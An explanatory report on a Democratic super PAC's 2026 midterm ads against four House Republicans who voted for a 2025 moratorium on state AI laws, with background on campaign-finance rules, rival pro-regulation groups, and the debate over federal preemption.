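# The $4 million Tomorrow Together ads against four House Republicans over the 2025 vote to block state AI laws

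## The ad campaign, its sponsors and the four seats

In October 2026, three weeks before the US midterm elections, a new Democratic political committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of advertising against four Republican members of the House of Representatives: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. The ads attacked all four for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI).

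The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and Republicans defended it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules that could slow innovation. It never took effect because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from the bill. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report on the ads, described preemption as a once niche question that had become a core theme of attack ads in battleground states.

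### Tomorrow Together and the rules on its spending

Rob Flaherty, formerly President Joe Biden's digital strategy chief, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders, launched Tomorrow Together in September 2026. Most of what is public about their plans comes from an interview with Politico, which Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) summarizes. Besides defeating four Republicans, they hoped to show their own party that a populist stance against the technology industry wins votes. Democrats disagreed about how to treat Silicon Valley, and some of the party's largest donors had funded groups that wanted lighter rules on AI. "It's as much an experiment as it is an ad buy," Flaherty told Politico. Ganapathy saw "zero risk" in opposing the heads of big technology companies.

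The group is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a super PAC millions of dollars but could give a House candidate no more than $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election.

Two court decisions in 2010 produced this arrangement. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates, reasoning that such spending does not corrupt in the way a gift to a candidate can. A federal appeals court then held in *SpeechNow v. FEC* that, for the same reason, contributions to a group that only spends independently do not corrupt either. New super PACs still cite *SpeechNow* when they register. In a letter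 filed with the FEC's *Statement of Organization* (2015), one committee cites the case as its basis for raising unlimited funds and promises to make no contributions to federal candidates, "whether direct, in-kind, or via coordinated communications."

Super PACs make independent expenditures, which urge a candidate's election or defeat. The group makes them without coordinating with any campaign and reports them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). On the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, the filer certifies under penalty of perjury that it did not act "in cooperation, consultation, or concert with" a candidate, or at a candidate's request or suggestion. So the Democrats running against the four incumbents could not commission or veto the Tomorrow Together ads. Federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a broadcaster's lowest advertising rate in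 the 60 days before a general election, so a million dollars from a super PAC usually buys less airtime than a million from a campaign.

It is unclear who financed Tomorrow Together, or whether the group disclosed its donors before the election. A super PAC must report its donors, unlike the "dark money" groups that Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes, which spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. But a dark money group can give to a super PAC, in which case the public learns only the name of the intermediary. The last regular report before the November 3 election covered money received through October 14, and the next was due on December 3. Tomorrow Together began work in September, announced its House ads on October 13 and announced more ads ten days later. Anyone who gave in the second half of October could therefore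 stay unnamed until a month after the election. Neither Raw Story nor Curi names a donor, and neither does an Associated Press report from after the election, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

That later report shows that the founders meant the group to last. On November 13, Tomorrow Together announced a research project, with an initial $1.1 million, on how to talk with voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election.

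### The content of the ads

The campaign ran several ads on different subjects, all with the same ending. According to Raw Story, some warned that AI chatbots could "groom" and "manipulate" young users, then attacked the incumbent for voting to block state-level safety laws.

Other ads raised a much wider range of issues. They tied the incumbents' votes to job losses and to fears about data centers, the large computing sites whose demand for electricity had become a local grievance in many states. They also mentioned "the end of the world."

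David Shor, a prominent analyst at Blue Rose Research, a data firm that works for Democrats, thought the last of these was sound, though it looks odd in a House race. He had seen a spike in fears that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and he expected "enormous dividends" for the first politicians who could speak about the subject in what he called a "sci-fi register."

All of the ads ended with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours." The slogan presents a vote about which level of government may regulate AI as a vote about money, with the industry on one side and households on the other. It mentions no technology, so it could follow an ad about chatbots as easily as one about electricity bills. It also fits the founders' wider argument with their party, which was more about the power of technology companies than the details of any AI law.

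Flaherty called AI "a nitroglycerin issue." Ganapathy said Republicans were on the wrong side of an "80-20" question, referring to how the two men saw the split in public opinion. The four incumbents' campaigns did not immediately respond to Politico's request for comment.

Neither Raw Story's account nor Curi's names any television station or online platform that carried the ads, or gives the spending in each district. An even split of the $4 million would have been $1 million per seat.

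### One purchase or two

News coverage gives two dates for the House campaign. Politico reported it on October 13. On October 29, five days before the election, Curi reported that Tomorrow Together was launching a $4 million campaign against the same four incumbents over the same vote, and called the purchase new. Taken at face value, the two reports would mean the group had spent $8 million on the four seats.

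Tomorrow Together very probably made one $4 million purchase of House ads rather than two. The best evidence is an Associated Press report after the election, carried by ABC News, that the group spent $6.5 million in the midterms on behalf of candidates who wanted more regulation. That equals one House purchase plus the $2.5 million the group announced for two Senate races. Two House purchases would have brought the total to $10.5 million.

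Curi's article was based on surveys of the four districts, which Tomorrow Together had commissioned from the firm Workbench Strategy. Their main finding was that voters worried more about efforts to block state AI regulation than about data center controversies. The October 13 report had already included a nearly identical finding from the group's own polling. Only the detail of the surveys, which the group had given to Axios as an exclusive, seems to have been new on October 29.

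The $6.5 million figure is uncertain because it is round and a group may spend less than it announces. The group's itemized FEC reports are the proper way to check it, since the form for independent expenditures requires the date, amount, payee and candidate for each payment. Those entries would also show how much went to each district and when.

The ads had three weeks to reach voters if they began in mid-October, but five days if they began on October 29. By October 29 many people had already voted, especially in Arizona, where most of the electorate votes early.

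Tomorrow Together's $4 million campaign was small by the standards of the 2026 election. AI developers and the people who lead or finance them had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups, by Campaign Legal Center's count. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president and investors, and Public First, which favors tighter regulation than its rival and whose donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York City, more than five times the cost of Tomorrow Together's House campaign.

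The AI networks largely stayed out of competitive general election races. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to those races. Their total was somewhat above $50.7 million, so that share was roughly $3 million. Tomorrow Together was a minor spender on AI politics as a whole, but the $4 million it spent in seats that could decide control of Congress was probably about as much as the two big networks combined had spent on such seats.

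### The four seats

Nearly every House Republican had voted for the budget bill in May 2025, so the same ad could have run against some two hundred members. These four stood out because their last elections were close. The table gives each incumbent's 2024 margin, which is the winner's share of the vote minus the runner-up's, in percentage points.

| District | Area | Republican incumbent | Democratic opponent in 2024 | 2024 margin |
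|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin 3 | Western Wisconsin, including La Crosse and Eau Claire | Derrick Van Orden | Rebecca Cooke | 2.7 |
| Arizona 6 | Southeastern Arizona, including part of Tucson | Juan Ciscomani | Kirsten Engel | 2.5 |
| Pennsylvania 8 | Northeastern Pennsylvania, including Scranton | Rob Bresnahan | Matt Cartwright | 1.6 |
| Michigan 7 | Mid-Michigan, including Lansing | Tom Barrett | Curtis Hertel | 3.7 |

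Curi called all four seats competitive swing districts and noted that each is in a presidential battleground state. That made them useful places to test a message for a group looking ahead to 2028.

Wisconsin's 3rd district drew the most attention. Wisconsin Public Radio's *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin's Most Competitive Congressional Race* (2026) described the contest as the state's most competitive House race. Van Orden won the seat in 2022 after a long-serving Democrat retired, and in 2026 he faced a rematch with Cooke. Bauer's *Trump ally in Wisconsin sticks close to the president* (2026) described her as an activist and part-time waitress who grew up on a dairy farm.

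*In Wisconsin, Dems seek to flip what was once a moderate congressional district* (Lopez-Stane, 2026) reports that Cooke treated Van Orden's loyalty to President Donald Trump as his weakness in a district that was once among the most moderate in the country. AI regulation was not the main line of attack in the race. AI also became an issue in August, when Van Orden's campaign posted an AI-made video on social media and set off a local argument about deception and free speech.

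Tomorrow Together also faced far richer groups on the other side there. Kremer (2026), in *Elon Musk-Funded Groups Have Spent Millions to Elect Van Orden*, reported that Musk had spent $276 million nationwide since July to defend the slim Republican majorities in Congress. The AI ads added perhaps $1 million, a modest amount for a race of this kind.

In Arizona's 6th district, Ciscomani beat Engel, a Democrat, in 2022 and 2024. JoAnna Mendoza, a Marine Corps veteran, began running for the Democratic nomination in 2025.

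Based on the 2024 results, Bresnahan of Pennsylvania was the most vulnerable of the four. He had unseated Cartwright, a six-term Democrat, by about 6,000 votes and was defending the seat for the first time. Paige Cognetti, the mayor of Scranton, entered the race as a Democrat in 2025.

Barrett was also a first-term member. He lost to Elissa Slotkin in Michigan's 7th district in 2022 and won the seat in 2024, when she gave it up to run for the Senate. Democrats chose his 2026 opponent in an August primary whose candidates included Matt Maasdam, the political organizer William Lawrence and Bridget Brink, a former ambassador to Ukraine. Before that primary, News From The States' *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* listed the seat among those likely to be the most hotly contested in the nation.

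### The extension to two Senate races

On October 23 Tomorrow Together added $2.5 million of ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) in Semafor. Husted, whom Ohio's governor had appointed to JD Vance's old seat in January 2025, faced the former senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, in one of the most expensive contests in the country. Marshall, by contrast, was running in a state that has not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1932.

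In Ohio, the new money was very small compared with other outside spending. By late October, outside groups had reported spending $112.3 million against Husted and $168.8 million against Brown, according to Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads* (2026), a tracker of political advertising. If Tomorrow Together had put the whole $2.5 million into Ohio, that would have equaled about 2 percent of the spending against Husted. The same sum could matter more in Kansas, where a Senate race normally attracts far less outside money.

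The group could not accurately make the same charge against Senators Husted and Marshall that it had made against the four House members. Neither man was in the House in May 2025, and both voted in the Senate on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it.

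## Two strategies among supporters of AI rules: attack Republicans or recruit them

Supporters of AI regulation disagreed in 2026 about how to treat Republicans. Tomorrow Together wanted to use the issue to defeat them and to make it a Democratic issue. Public First Action, a much richer group, backed candidates of both parties and tried to build support for AI rules among conservatives. Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC, opposed candidates in either party whom the AI industry supported.

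### The case for attacking Republicans

In a New York Times op-ed that AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race* quotes at length, Flaherty argued that Democrats should campaign against the industry. Amodei had predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Flaherty thought that telling people they had no say in such a change was "a recipe for backlash." He wrote that public anger could give Democrats a larger coalition that included both an unemployed 25-year-old software engineer in Tucson and an underemployed autoworker in Detroit. Because some Republicans had already begun to warn about AI, he urged his party to "monopolize" the issue or risk losing voters it took for granted.

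General distrust of AI companies hurts an incumbent only if voters connect the incumbent with those companies. The May 2025 House vote provided that connection, but few voters were likely to know about it because the moratorium was one short-lived provision in a very large budget bill. This helped the sponsors, since an ad that tells voters something new is more likely to change minds than one that repeats a familiar complaint. The attack was also easier to explain than the defense, because "He voted to block AI safety laws" takes only a few seconds to say and the case against a patchwork of state rules takes longer.

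A candidate on the unpopular side of what Ganapathy called an "80-20 issue" has no good reply, because defending the vote restates the unpopular position and silence leaves the charge unanswered. But a lopsided split does not show how much people care, and the founders' own allies had reason for caution on that point. *Washington wakes to the politics of doom* (Tharp, 2026) cited data from Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, that ranked AI 29th in importance among voters' concerns. The same data showed AI rising faster than any other issue over the previous year, which may have mattered more to a group looking ahead to 2028.

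Shor's advice to speak openly about catastrophe depended on timing. He told Politico that AI had "graduated from being this really niche issue" to something ordinary people discussed, while few politicians were yet talking about its worst dangers.

Public attention jumped after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew more than 170 million views. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, put out statements within 48 hours.

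Candidates said much less about AI. Tharp checked the websites of 26 candidates in 13 fairly close Senate races, and only six mentioned AI as an issue. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, was an exception, and warned a campaign rally of "existential risk to the human species." The others' silence fits Shor's view that politicians were missing an opportunity, but it also fits Tharp's explanation that candidates were talking about the cost of living because voters cared more about it.

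President Trump made the attack easier. He dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX" while Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk were asking for more government oversight, according to Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Flaherty later gave Trump much of the credit for the Democrats' position. He told the Associated Press, in the November report that ABC News carried, that the issue had been "a jump ball" at the start of the election cycle because voters did not know whom to trust. By late October, Tomorrow Together's surveys showed Democrats leading by seven to ten points in the four districts on holding AI executives accountable.

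### The dispute inside the Democratic Party

Flaherty hoped his "experiment" would convince other Democrats, who had been arguing for more than a year about whether to oppose the AI industry or work with it.

Many of the Democrats who wanted to work with the tech industry were centrists. In July 2025 the New Democrat Coalition, a group of center-left House members, published a platform called "An Innovation Agenda." It shared the Republicans' emphasis on innovation, and Axios (2025) reported that its drafters recognized that the party had lost valuable allies in Silicon Valley. That September, Chamber of Progress, a trade association that Apple, Google and other technology companies fund, began a project to repair the party's relationship with the industry and hired Dave Vorland to lead it. He said openly that Democrats could benefit from the industry's money, according to Bloomberg Government's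 *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025).

Part of organized labor was on the same side because data centers employ construction workers, and some building-trades unions had formed partnerships with AI companies. Brent Booker, president of the Laborers' International Union of North America, argued that the centers would be built anyway and that the country should make sure union members built them. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, two progressives considering presidential runs, were much more critical of the companies, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). A populist campaign against the industry therefore risked dividing the Democratic base.

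In January 2026 the quarrel reached Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. He had appointed Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee to head a new commission on AI policy, and advocacy groups wrote to him to complain that its leaders had deep ties to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026).

Some of the Democratic Party's biggest donors also funded the industry side. The founding funders of Leading the Future, the main industry super PAC, included Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who has long given to Democrats. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists him with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Democratic candidates could favor AI rules and still get the group's support, provided those rules were mostly federal. In May 2026 it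 endorsed three Democrats who had each said that AI needed regulating, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

A candidate who attacked the industry gave up that help and might attract heavy spending against them. Ganapathy addressed this fear by claiming that opposing technology executives carried "zero risk." The four House races could only partly test that claim, because most voters in a swing-seat general election choose by party, and a Democrat with industry money against them still has the party's voters. The danger is greater in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and advertising can matter more. Alex Bores, the New York Democrat whom the two big AI networks had fought over, lost his primary in June.

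Democrats still had no agreed position on AI that summer. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026), an August commentary, called this a failure of leadership, though it conceded that parties rarely write new platforms for midterm elections. Several groups were trying to fill the gap before 2028. Veterans of the Obama and Biden administrations started the American Innovation Policy Forum in July to define a center-left view of AI, with listening sessions around the country, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

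After Coxon's resignation, prominent Democrats moved toward AI regulation, though not necessarily toward Flaherty's populism. Barack Obama told donors that the party should put AI regulation at the center of its agenda if it won the House. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies and on "kill switches," which let developers shut down their systems. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania gave a speech on what his state was doing. Both governors were likely presidential candidates, and both said that states could not regulate AI alone.

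Tomorrow Together also tried to shape the 2028 agenda with a post-election research project, which it announced as Democrats gathered in Denver for a conference on the party's future. Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, said getting AI right would be critical to winning votes. She also thought worse AI incidents were possible within a year, and wanted the group to be ready to help people if they happened. Shor told the conference that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties supported regulation. Flaherty took that as a reason for Democrats to press their advantage, but the finding is just as useful to people who want to persuade Republicans.

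### The case for recruiting Republicans

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It has ties to three super PACs: Defending Our Values (for Republicans), Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Public First PAC (bipartisan). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* put Anthropic's contribution at $20 million, a quarter of that total. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google also gave.

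Tomorrow Together was a minor part of the movement for AI rules. All super PACs on the side of regulation spent a total of $44.4 million up to November 6, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups involved. Tomorrow Together's $6.5 million is about 15 percent of that.

When the group announced its fundraising, Stewart explained its work with both parties by saying that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from adversaries such as China "are not partisan issues." His list suited a Republican audience because it left out the power of technology companies, which was the center of Flaherty's message, and included competition with China, which Republican leaders usually raise as an argument against regulation. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives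 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That was nearly four times what Tomorrow Together spent on its House ads.

The way Congress works is a strong argument for this approach. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and until then a federal law he opposes would need substantial Republican support, however many House seats Democrats won in 2026.

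The history of the moratorium supports the same conclusion. Republicans controlled the Senate in July 2025, so Democrats needed Republican votes to remove the provision. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, and all but one of the other Republicans who voted joined them. Tomorrow Together's ads therefore criticize Republicans for a vote on a provision that both parties later helped remove, in the best recent example of the two parties acting together on AI. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill in 2026, but he kept campaigning on AI safety and won a race for the state Senate.

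Public First Action tried to influence politicians partly by easing their fear of the AI industry's campaign money. Carson told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that he wanted candidates to know they could raise questions about AI without worrying that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep." Ganapathy gave Democrats a similar message, but he told them the danger was slight, whereas Carson offered money to protect candidates from it.

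Super PACs can protect a candidate without getting voters to think about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs, including Public First's two party arms, supported Texas candidates, mostly Republicans, with ads that did not mention the technology. Such ads can make a legislator grateful and more willing to listen, but they do not make AI a public issue. That fits poorly with another aim of Public First Action, which said in February that it wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

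Some ads on this side did discuss AI. Telecomlive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz* describes an ad about AI scams that ran in northern New Jersey. In it, the Anthropic-backed super PAC asked people to tell Gottheimer, the co-chair of the Democrats' AI commission, to vote against a bill that would block state protections. Tomorrow Together's ads concerned the same policy, but they punished Republicans for a vote already cast, whereas the super PAC put pressure on a Democrat before he voted.

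### Guardrails Alliance and industry money

Guardrails Alliance started in June 2026 with $5 million from technology workers, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). It attacked candidates for accepting the industry's support. In October it announced $1.2 million of online and streaming ads against three candidates backed by Leading the Future. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) names them as Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles. Flint and Feely had never served in Congress, so neither had voted on the moratorium.

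This meant the group targeted both parties, but its campaigns were likely to help Democrats more than Republicans. Gomez represented a safely Democratic district, and his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist, so his defeat would not have given Republicans a seat. Flint and Feely were running in competitive districts, where their defeat would help Democrats. Gage puts Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together in the same faction, the "AI Populists," and treats the AI safety super PACs as a separate one. That seems right, since both populist groups campaigned against the industry's influence, whereas Public First Action focused on electing legislators who would vote for safeguards.

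### Where the strategies conflict

The groups do not appear to have argued publicly with each other about partisan AI ads. Public First Action came closest to criticism when Stewart said that safeguards are not a partisan matter, but he was not talking about Tomorrow Together.

Such ads could make views on AI rules a matter of party loyalty. Republican voters with no firm view might come to oppose whatever Democrats supported, and a Republican legislator who favored safeguards would then seem to be agreeing with the other party's attack. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to think global warming had begun, but a decade later they were far apart. Researchers often attribute part of that split to voters taking cues from party leaders.

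garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, answered this worry directly at the end of November. When a policy is popular, the post argues, a partisan who takes it up gains in reputation and the policy does not suffer. Trump backed down on tariffs and on his crackdown in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because both were unpopular. Conservatives online praised Senator Sanders for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras even while insulting him. On this view the way to move Trump on AI is to make the issue matter much more to voters, and groups with large partisan audiences can help with that.

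These examples are weaker evidence about Congress than about Trump. He could reverse his policies in Minneapolis on his own, and the criticism only had to make him stop. A law on AI needs dozens of Republican legislators to vote for something new, and many of them worry more about a primary challenge than about Democrats. Still, it is hard to argue that Tomorrow Together's ads started the division. Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI a month earlier, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that any action by Congress would hand the AI race to China. On September 14, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called a federal consensus on AI rules that year "almost unimaginable." However, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican who was probably preparing to run for president, had distanced himself from Trump's position.

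Party control matters even to supporters of AI rules who would rather recruit Republicans. The majority party decides which bills reach the House floor, so a Republican who supported safeguards but voted for Johnson as speaker might never get to vote on them. The majority also controls committees, and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, was planning investigations of AI companies if his party won. Recruiting Republicans is most useful when a bill is close to passing, but a Democratic majority might be needed to get it that far. Public First's network mostly avoided this choice by spending in primaries, where it could help a friendly candidate of either party without affecting which party held the seat.

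The two strategies also differ in what would count as success. Tomorrow Together wanted the incumbents to lose and other Democrats to copy its message. Public First Action wanted a majority for safeguards, and each Republican who changed sides would bring that majority closer. Guardrails Alliance could succeed without winning any race if industry money became too embarrassing to give or accept. Brockman had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers whom Guardrails Alliance had helped to rally.

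Republicans who changed sides would make new AI laws more likely, but they would also weaken the contrast that Tomorrow Together's ads depended on and make the issue harder to "monopolize." A party that wins votes on an issue has some reason to keep the argument going. But Flaherty's op-ed said that Democrats should address the public's anger as well as channel it, and nothing in the group's record suggests that it would oppose a bipartisan law.

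The two strategies can also reinforce each other. A Republican who has seen colleagues attacked for supporting the moratorium has more reason to accept support for opposing it. The LessWrong post favors both strategies for similar reasons, and recommends funding right-wing groups concerned about AI risk as well as partisan critics of Trump. It adds that most groups will accept money from a donor who also funds the other side.

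## The case for one national rule in place of state AI laws

The Republicans whom these groups attacked or courted argued that AI is a national product, so Congress should set the rules for it rather than the states. Most of the AI industry and some Democrats agreed. But supporters of blocking state laws disagreed about whether Congress had to write its own rules first.

### The arguments for preemption

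People in every state use the same chatbots, and a company cannot easily train one model for Ohio and another for Texas. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that AI development was "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and Congress has used that power to block state laws before. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* compares the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. Courts can also strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House committee that Congress should not wait for judges to decide which AI laws fail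 that test.

Supporters also said that differing state laws burden small firms the most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted this, and the American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups, complained of having to follow many states' rules "on a paper-thin budget." Both statements appear in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a set of endorsements published by the Senate Commerce Committee while its chairman, Ted Cruz, was trying to keep the moratorium in the budget bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the provision in the House, pointed to more than a thousand AI bills pending in state legislatures. That number overstates the burden, since most state bills never pass. States had enacted dozens by July 2025, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*.

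The burden on a startup also depends on what the law covers. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, said his state's AI law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI." He asked Congress to preempt such laws, as Thierer noted in his testimony at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. Illinois legislators, by contrast, passed a bill in 2026 that dealt with the largest AI models, and a law of that kind costs a small company little or nothing directly.

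Cruz also objected that one large state could make policy for the rest. A company that sells nationwide may find it simplest to follow California's rules everywhere, and Texans cannot vote for California's legislators. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a fact sheet from Cruz's side, argued that no one state should have "the power to set AI rules for the entire country." The Club for Growth, a conservative group, named California and Colorado as the states of concern. But Texas and Utah had AI laws too, and not all Republicans there supported Cruz's provision. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called it "federal overreach."

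Supporters most often cited competition with China. "In China, they're not doing this on a province level," said Thom Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune that a state-by-state system would slow the United States down. Neither estimated the delay. AI companies were already complying with the European Union's rules, which *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) calls substantially more onerous than anything the states had adopted.

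### Three proposals that people confuse

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 included no federal standard to replace the state laws it blocked. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported it, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Consumer Technology Association said the moratorium would give Congress space to write a national framework. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast."

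Supporters of the moratorium described its effect on existing state laws differently. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* said laws already in effect would stand. The National Retail Federation said in its endorsement that it supported a pause on enforcing both existing and future laws.

Replacing state laws with a federal standard also overrides the states, but it requires companies to follow national rules. President Trump asked for this in November 2025, when he wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard." Software companies wanted it because their customers would face a single set of requirements. Supporters differed widely on what the standard should contain. The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" one, while some members of Congress wanted audits and fines. A politician who supports "one national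 standard" may therefore want much more or much less AI regulation than most states have.

Under a federal minimum, Congress sets rules for the whole country and states may add stricter ones, as they do with the minimum wage. People in states with no AI law would gain some protection, and no state would lose any. Consumer groups and unions insisted most strongly that states keep this freedom. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, attacked a 2026 House draft because it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." But a federal minimum would not resolve the companies' main complaint, because they would still have to track fifty legislatures.

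### Replies to the case and supporters' answers

Opponents' main objection to the moratorium was that Congress had no AI rules to replace the state laws. California House Democrats wrote to Senate leaders that blocking state guardrails "without any meaningful federal alternative" was inconsistent with American leadership in AI. The Dispatch reported that only one AI bill had made it through committee by July 2025, and it was nothing like a comprehensive framework. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that if Washington didn't act and the states couldn't, Congress would in effect have decided to put innovation above everything else.

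The American Innovators Network answered that a pause would give federal and state officials time to cooperate, and that federal agencies were already building the tools for national oversight. But a ten-year pause would have removed much of the pressure on Congress, because companies that no longer had to worry about state laws would have had less reason to accept a federal one. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who wanted a single national policy, said that the states' eagerness to act had brought the matter "to a focal point." Detailed Republican proposals for federal rules appeared in 2026, after the moratorium had failed and while states were still passing laws.

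A second objection was that states respond faster to harms that people can already see. Sanders and Schneier wrote that the states' advantage was "speed and locality," and that state experiments could improve later federal policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, listed protections at risk, including requirements that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot and that a human doctor review medical records. Washington's Democratic attorney general and Tennessee's Republican attorney general jointly warned that the moratorium would leave consumers exposed to AI fraud, according to *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, a Senate Commerce Committee release about an event with opponents of the measure.

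Supporters replied that states could still punish harmful conduct. The American Innovators Network said that the pause affected only laws on how a company designs or trains a model, not laws on how a platform operates, such as age checks. This is a sensible way to divide state and federal authority, and the White House used a similar one in 2026. But it does not fully answer the objection, because some harms come from design. A legislature that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm may have to regulate how companies build them.

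Sanders and Schneier also argued that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs had all coped with local regulation. Cars are a poor example, because federal law sets vehicle safety standards and generally bars states from setting different ones for the same feature. The car industry shows that a strict national standard can work, but it doesn't support blocking state rules before such a standard exists.

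It is unclear whether any of the four Republicans in Tomorrow Together's ads ever publicly defended the moratorium or took a position on state AI laws, since their campaigns did not immediately respond to Politico. They could have said they wanted a national standard, but the bill they voted for did not contain one. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who also voted for the bill, distanced herself from the moratorium instead, saying she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there."

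### Leading the Future

The AI industry's main political network, Leading the Future, backed candidates who wanted one national framework. Zac Moffatt, a former digital director for Mitt Romney, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, launched the network in August 2025. They hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Vlasto worked for both groups.

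Moffatt and Vlasto said they would support candidates committed to a framework that "creates American jobs" and protects users. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest backer, had endorsed a moratorium without any framework, which gives some support to NOTUS's reading.

The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centers in mid-October 2026. An affiliated dark money group, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns.

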